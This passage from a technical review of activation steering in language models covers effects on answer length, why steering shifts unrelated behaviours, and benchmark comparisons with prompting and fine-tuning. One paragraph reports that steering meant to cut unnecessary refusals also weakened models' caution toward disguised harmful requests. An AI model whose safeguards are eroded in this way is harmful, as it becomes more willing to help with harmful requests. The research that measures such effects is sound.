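Herbster and colleagues don't describe what the extra text contained. But strong compassion steering also pushed accuracy on MMLU, which has four options per question, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the long answers are more likely to come from a breakdown than from extra sympathy. The jump in length also came at a strength of 4, twice what they selected for their other tests.

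In Qwen3.6-27B, adding a fixed vector did not lengthen the answers. The longest answers came from the unsteered model with a system prompt for the good behaviour. For compassion, these averaged several hundred tokens, while the dismissive answers and the steered answers were both far shorter. The comparison isn't entirely fair to steering, because the steered model still had the instruction to be dismissive.

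These results cover two traits in two models, and only one of the four combinations showed a large increase. Larger comparisons haven't measured length. Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours but scored only the trait, coherence and relevance, and Yang and colleagues cut off their judged answers at 128 tokens. No published study seems to compare answer length under representation engineering, prompting and fine-tuning for a target unrelated to length, so the idea that representation engineering makes models more verbose than the alternatives is untested.

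### Steering length on purpose

Steering can target length directly. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) added an instruction such as "The answer should be brief" to each request in a set. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, with and without the instruction, and used the average difference as a conciseness vector. They built a verbosity vector the same way from instructions such as "Provide a long answer".

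They tested the vectors on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with 50 requests that didn't mention length. Raising the strength of the conciseness vector made the answers shorter, and raising the strength of the verbosity vector made them longer. One request asked for a film plot involving a dream, fist fighting and superpowers:

| Strength of the conciseness vector | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
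| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The 23-word answer is still a usable plot, in which a girl dreams of a superpower and saves her village. The conciseness vector also made the model keep more often to a limit of one to five sentences already set in the prompt. The shorter answers were less complete, but Stolfo and colleagues saw a similar loss when they asked for short answers in the prompt.

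In later tests, steering could shorten answers much less. Bhandari and Wade built a vector from pairs of verbose and terse texts and used it on four models that had to reason step by step. When they steered towards verbosity, answers lengthened gradually at first. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median length rose from 203 to 258 tokens as the steering strength went from 0 to 40. At higher strengths, answers approached the length limit, and eventually none finished properly. When steered towards terseness, the models shortened their answers a little and then suddenly wrote nothing.

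| Model | Typical activation norm | Strengths with few failures | Most shortening before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | −40 to 40 | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | −200 to 200 | 12% |

The safe ranges differ so much partly because the models' activations differ in size. Size explains only part of the difference, since a strength of 40 is just 15% of the typical activation norm in Qwen, while 8 is 85% of it in Llama. Bhandari and Wade used about ten prompts per strength in each run, so the exact boundaries are uncertain. Their models, tasks and vector source all differ from those of Stolfo and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain why Phi-3's answers shortened so much more.

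A third way to find a length direction is to train a linear probe to predict how many tokens are left in an answer. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B in *How Much is Left?*, then used the probe's weights to steer the model on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school maths benchmark. Unsteered answers averaged 227 tokens. Steering at layer 24 lowered the average to 155 at a strength of −8 and raised it to 283 at a strength of 8. At most 2.1% of answers reached the 1,024-token limit, so most of the increase must come from answers that ended normally.

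The effect on length depended heavily on the layer. At a strength of 4, the same method made answers shorter at layer 8 but made most of them reach the length limit at layer 16. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 after seeing these results. They didn't check whether the steered answers were correct, and they didn't test random vectors of the same size.

Steering towards shorter answers can also remove an answer's content while the text is still grammatical. In an example from *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the system prompt asked for fewer than five words, while the user asked for the capital of China in at least 30. Steering towards the system prompt had little effect on length at strengths of 2 and 5. At 7, the model named Beijing in a single sentence. At 8, it wrote a generic statement with no information, and at 10 the text was incoherent.

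### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, and much of it consists of checks that change nothing. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tried to remove these checks by steering. The method uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to turn a description back into an activation. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt, and edited each description to replace the predicted doubt with the next step of the solution. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations for the edited and original descriptions. Vitenko added this vector at paragraph breaks in the chain of thought, after the first 256 tokens.

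The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with accuracy changes in percentage points. The comparison prompt was an instruction to solve the problem concisely.

| Problems | Tokens saved by steering | Accuracy change | Tokens saved by prompt | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.8% | −0.82 | 34.9% | −0.09 |
| MATH-500 (harder) | 31.3% | −3.05 | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Competitions (hardest) | 14.1% | −7.0 | not reported | not reported |

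Steering saved more tokens than the prompt did but also reduced accuracy more. This loss grows as problems get harder, probably because harder problems need more of the checks that steering removes. With its strength adjusted for each model, the vector also saved 30 to 35% of tokens in larger Qwen3 models on another set of maths problems.

Vitenko's control experiment bears more directly on accidental lengthening. Three random vectors, as large as the activations they were added to, made the model's output 5 to 8% longer on MATH-500 and 0 to 19% longer on easy GSM8K problems. Accuracy barely changed. Adding a random vector can therefore make a reasoning model write more, although most of these tokens are in the chain of thought, which users may never see.

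Steering too strongly can make answers longer instead of shorter. At a strength of 1.5, the vector shortened the output of the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, by 22.5% on competition problems. At a strength of 2, 39% of the model's attempts ran to the token limit, which Vitenko attributes to loops.

### How length gets into a vector by accident

In the invented case, the formality vector also pushed towards longer answers because its formal examples happened to be longer than the plain ones. That case assumes that activations contain something like a length coordinate.

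Merzouk and colleagues' results suggest that steered answers do become longer. At the last token of a GSM8K prompt, before Llama-3.1-8B had written anything, a linear probe predicted the length of the coming answer with an average error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. If the positive and negative examples differ in length, some of this information can end up in the difference between their average activations.

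Examples that show a trait often differ in length from those that don't. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) compares the lengths of answers from models prompted to adopt various styles. Answers prompted to be "engaging" were longer in 74.6% of comparisons, "outgoing" ones in 71.5%, "impartial" ones in 42.6%, and "efficient" ones in 20.9%. An experimenter who built an "engaging" vector from such answers would mostly be comparing longer texts with shorter ones.

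Longer answers also tended to win on friendliness and empathy in these comparisons. If a judge gives longer answers higher trait scores, an experimenter who picks the steering strength with the best trait score may also be selecting for longer answers.

Supervised training can also produce a steering vector that makes answers longer. If the positive examples are long, training favours a vector that delays the end-of-text token. RePS corrects its loss for length, but its positive and negative examples can still differ in length.

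A difference in length between the training examples doesn't always carry over to the steered answers. Herbster and colleagues built their compassion vector from answers the model wrote under compassionate and dismissive prompts. In the tests, Qwen's compassionate answers were much longer than its dismissive ones, so its training examples probably differed in length too. Yet the fixed vector did not make Qwen's answers longer.

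### How to test for it

To test whether length differences within the training pairs affect the length of steered answers, an experimenter can build two vectors for the same concept, one from ordinary pairs and one from pairs of equal length. Selecting or rewriting pairs to match in length is better than cutting the longer text, which would leave it without a proper ending. The experimenter then compares each vector's token counts with those of the unsteered model on the same prompts, using strengths at which both vectors express the concept equally well. The token limit should let nearly all normal answers finish, and the experimenter should count loops, unfinished answers and empty answers separately.

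If only the vector from ordinary pairs makes answers longer, the examples are probably the cause. If both vectors do, steering with random vectors of the same size can show how much of the increase comes from the disturbance alone. Any remaining increase may come from the concept itself, since an engaging or compassionate answer may need more words.

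## Why does steering change more than its target?

Researchers usually offer three explanations for the side effects of steering. The added vector may push activations outside the range the model was trained on, it may carry other concepts along with the target, or it may steer tokens where the target concept doesn't belong. The evidence is strongest for the second explanation. Experiments show that steering towards one behaviour changes many others while the text stays fluent, and that random vectors change them very little. They also show that an activation's norm affects how stable the output is. The claims that activations leave their normal range and that steering every token equally does harm are still mostly inferences.

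### Activations outside the usual range

A trained model produces only some of the activations that are mathematically possible. Papers often call this set the *activation manifold* and describe anything far from it as *off-manifold*. The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists leaving the manifold as one hypothesis for steering failures. If steering did this, later layers would have to process input unlike anything in their training, and the text might become incoherent.

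Steering often changes the activation by a large amount. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the steering vector often needs a norm similar to or greater than the activation's. If the two vectors have equal norms and are at right angles, their sum points 45° away from the original activation and has a norm 41% larger.

Several papers rely on this explanation without testing it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model's abilities decline as activations move away from the manifold. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) calls it only a possible reason for the loss of fluency.

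The meta-model study is the most direct test of the off-manifold explanation. It used a diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic samples step by step, to move steered activations back towards natural ones. The activations came from a base Llama model with 8 billion weights, steered with autoencoder features. The correction gave a better trade-off between concept and fluency than steering alone. This supports the explanation, but the correction changes many aspects of an activation at once, so it doesn't isolate the one that matters.

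Other evidence is harder to interpret. When *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered for less toxicity, more fear or more sadness, the intended effect levelled off as steering strength increased, while perplexity and repetition rose sharply. Safeguards reduced these side effects without weakening the steering, which the paper attributes to keeping activations on the manifold. But one safeguard penalized repeated tokens, which reduces repetition without acting on the activations.

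### Direction and norm

An activation can be unusual in its direction, its norm or both. Aparin and Gaintseva tested the two separately on datasets for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained linear probes on the original activations, on activations rescaled to a norm of 1, and on the norms alone. Probes on the rescaled activations performed almost as well as probes on the originals, while probes on the norms alone performed near chance, so the information about these concepts is in the direction.

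They then varied the norm while keeping the direction fixed:

$$h' = \beta\, r\left(\gamma\, u + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; w\right)$$

Here *r* is the original norm, *u* is the concept direction and *w* is the direction of the rest of the activation. The number γ, which ranges from −1 to 1, sets how closely the result aligns with the concept, and β rescales the norm. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity on Wikipedia text by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the target concept moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Because only the norm differed, this experiment shows that the norm itself affects stability.

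Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that rotating an activation strongly at a fixed norm leaves too little room for other information. If an activation initially contains none of the concept, rotating it to γ = 0.7 shrinks the rest of it to √(1 − 0.49), or 71% of its original size. Scaling the result by β = 1.2 brings the rest back to 86%. Using plain addition to reach the same angle keeps the rest at 100% and increases the norm to 1.4 times the original. This would explain why, at high strengths, addition did much less damage than rotation to the same angle.

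An activation with an ordinary norm can therefore still be harmful. The norm also doesn't fully explain the harm. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector at every token, shrinking the resulting activations back to their original norms made little difference. They steered only one layer per model, three-quarters of the way through, so the best combination of angle and norm may differ at other layers.

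### Directions that carry several concepts

Two concepts are *entangled* if their directions are not at right angles. Adding a vector for one then also changes the amount of the other. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two directions, each with a norm of 1, then adding α*u*₁ changes the second concept by

$$\alpha\,(u_1 \cdot u_2)$$

If the steering vector has a dot product of 0.3 with another concept's direction, steering at a strength of 2 also shifts the model's activations by 0.6 along that direction. Braun gives an example from word embeddings, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse" because the gender direction overlaps with differences between professions. Some overlap may be unavoidable. Toxic text usually has a negative tone, so a vector that removes toxicity will tend to make text more positive.

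A vector can also pick up an unwanted concept from its training examples, as Xu's analogy vector did with the word "Imagine". Better examples can fix this, but they can't separate concepts that the model represents with overlapping directions.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects across 18 datasets. They used five steering methods to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias in three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Their measure of entanglement is the typical size of the changes on everything except the target:

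$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where *y* is the score on dataset *d*. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If one score rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.1, the average change is zero but *E* is 0.1.

Steering changed reasoning scores by less than two percentage points on average. It had a much larger effect on moral and political judgements, and on social behaviours such as flattering users or prolonging a conversation unnecessarily. A test of knowledge or reasoning can therefore miss most of what steering changes.

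The side effects also depended on the vector, not just the target. In Llama 3.1 8B, two methods reduced unsupported factual claims, but one also made the model more faithful to text in its prompt, while the other made it less faithful.

Siu and colleagues discarded settings that changed the model's first-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set limit. The settings they kept still had side effects, so a general breakdown of the model is unlikely to be the cause. They suggest that the cause is *superposition*, in which a model represents many concepts with overlapping directions, but call this a "candidate hypothesis". To confirm it, researchers would have to isolate the overlapping features and show that the steering vector moves them.

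In Qwen2.5-14B, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) found that accuracy on six benchmarks fell as unintended movement along other directions increased, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. But stronger steering could separately increase the movement and lower accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

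Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied many more combinations. They defined 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, initiative and concision, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each. About 50 of these vectors reliably changed their own target in each model. The team applied them to Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on up to 96 prompts, at five strengths chosen so that the text didn't break down. A judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

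Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. Across the range of strengths, the median significant effect was a score change of 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest was more than one point. Random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points. In this range, then, the side effects come mainly from what a vector represents rather than from the disturbance that adding any vector causes.

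One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. It ranged from more concise answers to answers with more initiative, deeper explanations and more step-by-step support. Steering towards many different behaviours therefore also made answers more elaborate or more terse. This doesn't show that steering usually makes answers longer, because the effect went in both directions and the scores were a judge's ratings. Response length explained at most 19% of the side effects.

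Several behaviours on the list are about the amount of detail, and that alone could have produced this pattern. Ong and colleagues checked this by scoring unsteered answers on the same list. The main pattern in those scores explained only 9 to 10% of the variation, so the choice of behaviours probably isn't the main reason.

Many side effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases.

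Overlap between two vectors can't explain this, because *u*₁ · *u*₂ equals *u*₂ · *u*₁. The usual check, cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to a norm of 1), explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. A vector nearly at right angles to the refusal direction may therefore still change refusal.

Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by taking the later layers into account. From unsteered text, they learned a linear map *W* that estimates how a change at the steered layer appears four or five layers later. They also trained a probe *r*ⱼ to detect each behaviour *j* at the later layer. The forecast for the effect of vector *v*ᵢ on that behaviour is

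$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

This method can give different forecasts for the two directions of a pair. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases among the largest tenth of forecast effects, against 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. It was less useful for finding the largest side effects, for which ranking behaviours by how much other vectors had changed them worked better.

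### Side effects on unusual inputs

A vector can pass ordinary tests and still cause trouble when the input changes. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the word *specificity* for how well steering leaves everything but the target alone, and distinguish three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that behaviours closely related to the target stay intact.
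- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also survive unusual or adversarial inputs.

In one of their tests, they steered models to follow a passage in the prompt even when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. Steering worked and largely preserved a related ability, answering from memory when there was no passage, as well as fluency and benchmark scores. But when the prompt contained distracting information, the steered models were more likely to use it and answer wrongly. Testing only relevant passages would not have revealed this.

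Tests on refusal had a similar result. Steering reduced unnecessary refusals and mostly kept the models' caution about openly harmful requests, but it weakened their caution when the requests were disguised. This happened even when the training examples included harmful requests that the model should refuse. A supervised steering vector also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62% to 33%.

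Goyal and Daumé think overlapping activations explain the weaker caution. They plotted Qwen's activations at one layer and found that disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless ones than openly harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more cooperative with harmless requests could easily make it more cooperative with disguised ones too. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot from one model, and they didn't change the overlap to see whether the side effect would disappear.

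### The same push at every token

Unlike a prompt, a fixed vector shifts the model's activations by the same amount at every token, so it may disturb tokens unrelated to the concept. Braun adds that different prompts may need different strengths. Any single strength would then be too weak for some and too strong for others.

Two methods that vary the steering strength do less damage than constant steering, but the reason is unclear. A-PSR also learns from examples and steers every layer, which could explain its advantage. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian switched the vector off at some tokens, which may help just because it steers the model less.

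The choice of tokens clearly affects how much steering a model tolerates. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used these maximum strengths for difference of means:

| Tokens steered | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

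The maximum steering strength was the same for one prompt token as for every token of the answer, which suggests that damage doesn't depend only on the number of steered tokens. The maximum was much lower for steering the whole prompt, perhaps because this distorts the model's representation of the question, which every generated token draws on through attention. That could also make answers miss the question. But the table lists the highest strengths the researchers used, not measured breaking points, and it doesn't show which kind of damage came first.

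Isolating this cause would require comparing even and uneven pushes that use the same vector and express the concept equally well.

### Why the costs can overtake the benefits

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) analysed how benefits and side effects grow with steering strength. They used vectors with a norm of 1, so α is also the norm of the vector they added at each steered layer.

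They measured the wanted behaviour, *B*, as the probability of a wanted answer minus the probability of an unwanted one. If *B*₀ is the value without steering, then

$$B(\alpha) \ge \tanh\big(\Delta\lambda\alpha + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve, nearly straight in the middle and flat at the ends. The guaranteed gain therefore grows about linearly at first, unless the unsteered model almost never gives the wanted answer. The constant λ is the size of the change at the last layer per unit of steering strength, and Δ measures how clearly that change separates wanted from unwanted answers.

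They defined helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. With *P*₀ as its value without steering, the bound has the form

$$P(\alpha) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,c\,\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}k^2\alpha^2\big)}$$

where *k* reflects how much noise steering adds to the scores of possible answers, and *c* collects the remaining constants. Near zero, this limit falls with the square of α.

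A simplified case shows where the square comes from. Suppose a question has two equally likely wrong answers, and steering raises the score of one by *x* and lowers the other by *x*. Models turn scores into probabilities with exponentials, so the combined weight of the wrong answers changes by a factor of

$$\frac{e^{x} + e^{-x}}{2} \approx 1 + \frac{x^2}{2}$$

At *x* = 0.1, the two changes nearly cancel and the weight rises by only 0.5%, but at *x* = 1 it rises by 54%. The push towards the wanted behaviour doesn't cancel, because it favours wanted answers over unwanted ones throughout.

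The two bounds depend on three assumptions:

- The change in the last layer's activation grows in proportion to α, which Wolf and colleagues expect only at small strengths.
- That change separates all wanted answers from all unwanted ones by at least a fixed margin.
- On questions unrelated to the target, the change acts like random noise on the most likely tokens.

Wolf and colleagues checked these assumptions on Llama 2 13B and its chat version. The change at the last layer grew about linearly at small steering strengths, and the noise on the ten most likely tokens was roughly normal. Their check of the separation was weaker because it compared the averages of wanted and unwanted tokens, while the theorem requires a gap between every pair. That check also implied a Δλ between 0.1 and 0.3, whereas fitting the curve to the model's behaviour gave 0.5 to 3.

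The measured curves had roughly the predicted shapes. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive, with a moderate loss of accuracy on MMLU questions. Accuracy on programming problems also peaked near zero strength and fell along a similar curve.

The assumption of random noise is hard to extend to an answer's style. Ong and colleagues found that side effects on behaviours such as explanation depth follow a strong pattern, so they won't cancel out as random errors do. Wolf and colleagues' result is about correct answers to unrelated questions, and they didn't measure relevance, repetition or length. They expect fine-tuning to add less of this noise because it takes many small steps across several behaviours, but they didn't test that.

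An invented example shows what a linear gain and a quadratic loss imply. Let the gain be 0.4α and the loss 0.1α², both in units that the user values equally. The net benefit is then

$$N(\alpha) = 0.4\alpha - 0.1\alpha^2$$

| Strength α | Gain | Loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

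The net benefit peaks at α = 2 and falls to zero at α = 4. A user who minds the side effects twice as much would do best at α = 1 and gain nothing at α = 2, so the best steering strength depends on the application as well as the model.

Wolf and colleagues' formulas give bounds, so they can't predict the exact numbers for a real model. Helpfulness may be lower than the upper limit, and the wanted effect may be larger than the guaranteed minimum. The example also assumes that the gain keeps growing, but many of the traits that Bas and Novak tested peaked and then faded. Once a trait starts to fade, the net benefit falls even faster than in the example.

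## How does steering score against prompting and fine-tuning?

In the two largest comparisons, a well-written prompt gave the best balance between expressing a concept and keeping the rest of the answer intact. Some steering methods express the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but their answers stray further from the question. Steering and fine-tuning score closer together, and fine-tuned models can stray as badly as steered ones. Earlier papers often found steering better than both prompting and fine-tuning, at least partly because they used different prompts, targets and measures.

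### AxBench

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 to compare steering, prompting and fine-tuning on far more concepts than earlier studies had covered. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts, such as references to rental services and elements of C++ syntax, came from automatic labels for autoencoder features. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a separate prompt for each concept to go before the user's request.

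The table shows the overall score, which combines concept expression, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. Each model's scores are averages across its two layers.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| SFT (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
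| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| LAT, the original method of Zou and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.127 |

Prompting had the highest average score, although it was less than half the maximum. Its lead came mostly from the 9B model. Several other methods scored nearly as well on the 2B model, but only prompting scored much higher on the 9B model than on the 2B.

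In the earlier example, steering with a vector for "positive sentiments" turned an explanation of natural selection into text about a picnic. When the model was prompted to express the same concept, it compared natural selection to an artist at work, then explained it with the example of birds' beaks. The judge gave the prompted answer 1 for concept expression and 2 for both relevance and fluency, a fairly good overall score of 1.5.

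LoReFT, or low-rank representation fine-tuning, trains small modules that change the activations at a few layers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues list it as a fine-tuning baseline, while Yang and colleagues count it as steering. If it counts as steering, it is the best steering method in AxBench, where it beat both LoRA and SFT.

The gap between LoRA and ReFT-r1 also depends on the measure. Wu and colleagues counted how often each method beat the autoencoder feature on the same concept, with ties worth half a win. LoRA and ReFT-r1 were almost level, with win rates of 82.5% and 81.8%. Prompting had a win rate of 94.5%, and difference of means had 58.7%.

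Steering had an advantage over prompting in the experiment, because each steering method could use the best of 14 strengths for each concept, while the prompt had no setting to adjust. But ReFT-r1 might have scored higher on steering with other training settings, because Wu and colleagues chose its settings by how well its vector detected concepts, whereas they chose those for LoRA and SFT by how well those methods steered.

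Raising the steering strength lowered relevance for every steering method. At the earlier layer of each model, concept expression rose and then fell, so beyond a certain strength both relevance and concept expression declined. At the later layers, concept expression mostly kept rising. ReFT-r1 expressed the concept more strongly than the other steering methods at any given level of relevance.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on Gemma-2-9B with newly written prompts and got a score of 1.079, almost the same as the original 1.075 for that set of concepts. The prompts averaged 93 tokens, which the model has to process with every request.

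### SteerScope

SteerScope, an October 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, compares 23 methods, including two kinds of prompt. It uses the same two Gemma models and the same kind of concepts as AxBench, but has 15 metrics. One measures concept expression, eleven measure side effects, and three cover performance in other languages and dependence on the training data.

Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the concept-specific prompt also had larger composite side effects. The strongest alternative to the prompt was A-PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating method. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that the eleven measures worsened by an average of 11% and 12% of their range.

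Heyman and Vandeputte still found that A-PSR beat prompting on overall score on AxBench, as did Yang and colleagues. On English prompts, A-PSR raised the overall score by 0.95 on the 2B model and 1.18 on the 9B model, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte traced the advantage to stronger concept expression, and on the 2B model it came with a noticeable drop in relevance. Some users may accept the side effects in return for stronger expression.

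The composite weights all eleven side effects equally, but few users would care equally about social bias, school mathematics and fluency, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method at any strength had both stronger concept expression and smaller side effects than the prompt. When they drew weights concentrated on a few side effects, the share fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a method that beats prompting.

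Such a user would have to check each measure that matters to them, because a method's rank on one was often a poor guide to its rank on another. On the 9B model, this was clearest for unnecessary refusals, where methods that did well on most other measures did not tend to do well and sometimes did worse.

Steering the 2B model with small positive strengths of some vectors raised its accuracy on MMLU. Reversing the vectors removed the gains or turned them into losses, so the improvement depended on the steering direction.

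### Fine-tuned and prompted models stray too

The individual scores are more useful than the composite for a user who wants answers to stay on the question. Yang and colleagues measured them using 20 English requests for each of 50 concepts, with each method set to the steering strength that gave its best composite score. The table shows changes relative to the unsteered 2B model, with each score on a scale from 0 to 2.

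| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-specific prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| SFT (13 concepts only) | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.096 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

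Difference of means lost less relevance than A-PSR, but only because it increased concept expression so little. It lost 0.84 points of relevance for each point of concept expression gained, compared with 0.37 for A-PSR, 0.28 for LoRA and 0.12 for the concept-specific prompt. These ratios are only a rough guide, since relevance doesn't fall in proportion to the gain in concept expression.

SFT lost more relevance than any steering method on this model, so steering isn't the only approach that can pull answers off-target. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from only 13 concepts. SFT may have lost relevance partly because its training answers put the concept ahead of coherence. But LoRA was trained on the same kind of answers and lost less than half as much relevance, so the training method or its settings probably matter too.

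Prompting can also make answers less relevant to the question. The fixed prompt instructs the model to include content related to the concept "even if it is not related to the question". It reduced relevance nearly three times as much as the concept-specific prompts did and added less of the concept. Even the concept-specific prompts came from a template that allowed the model to mention the concept out of context, so a prompt that also told the model to answer the question might do better.

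The results for the 9B model change some of the comparisons:

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-specific prompt | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 |
| LoRA | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| SFT (15 concepts only) | 0.860 | 0.527 | 0.207 |
| LoReFT | 1.225 | 0.389 | 0.130 |
| A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.241 | 0.910 | 0.218 |
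| Difference of means | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |

Here A-PSR expressed the concept much more strongly than LoRA and lost almost the same amount of relevance and fluency. It also came close to the fixed prompt's concept expression while losing less than half as much relevance. A researcher who compared steering only with the fixed prompt could reasonably conclude that steering keeps answers more relevant than prompting does, but would conclude the opposite if the baseline were the concept-specific prompt.

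ReFT-r1 lost 0.910 points of relevance on this model, nearly half the scale. This loss occurred at the steering strength with the best overall score, so choosing a strength by overall score doesn't guarantee relevant answers.

Fine-tuning fell further behind when training data was scarce. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR raised the 9B model's overall score by 0.91, SFT by 0.32 and LoRA by 0.09. The concept-specific prompt, which needs no training examples, raised it by 1.06. Yang and colleagues averaged these results over five samples of training examples, but kept the strengths they had chosen with the full set.

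### Prompts in other languages

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each answer with the unsteered model's answer in the same language, so that the model's weaker command of a language would not count as a side effect of steering. *Retention* is the gain in overall score in these four languages divided by the gain in English. The table shows results for the 2B model.

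| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-specific prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| SFT | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 68% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

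Most methods still added the concept in the other languages, but relevance loss grew for 11 of the 13 methods whose overall score had clearly improved in English. For difference of means, it more than doubled, even though the answers contained no more of the concept than in English. Someone who checks only for the concept can therefore think a vector works as well in Korean as in English, even if its answers are less relevant.

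In the two exceptions, relevance losses shrank, but so did concept gains, so neither is a clear success. For FLAS, which uses one network to generate interventions from concept descriptions, the concept gain fell from 1.06 to 0.47.

The larger model did better overall. Difference of means kept 88% of its gain and A-PSR kept 96%, about the same as the concept-specific prompt. Relevance losses still grew for most methods. LoRA's rose from 0.19 to 0.51, so fine-tuning on English examples has the same weakness.

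### Feature steering on exam questions

AxBench and SteerScope mostly test whether models work a given topic into their answers. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested styles of answering instead, and used larger models. It steered them with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a description such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates contrasting examples, finds autoencoder features that distinguish them and adjusts those features in the model.

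The researchers chose 14 behaviours, including humour, formality and empathy, and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to reason in writing before choosing an answer. GPT-4o-mini then scored the reasoning for behaviour and coherence on five-point scales. For prompting, they only added the description of the behaviour to the question.

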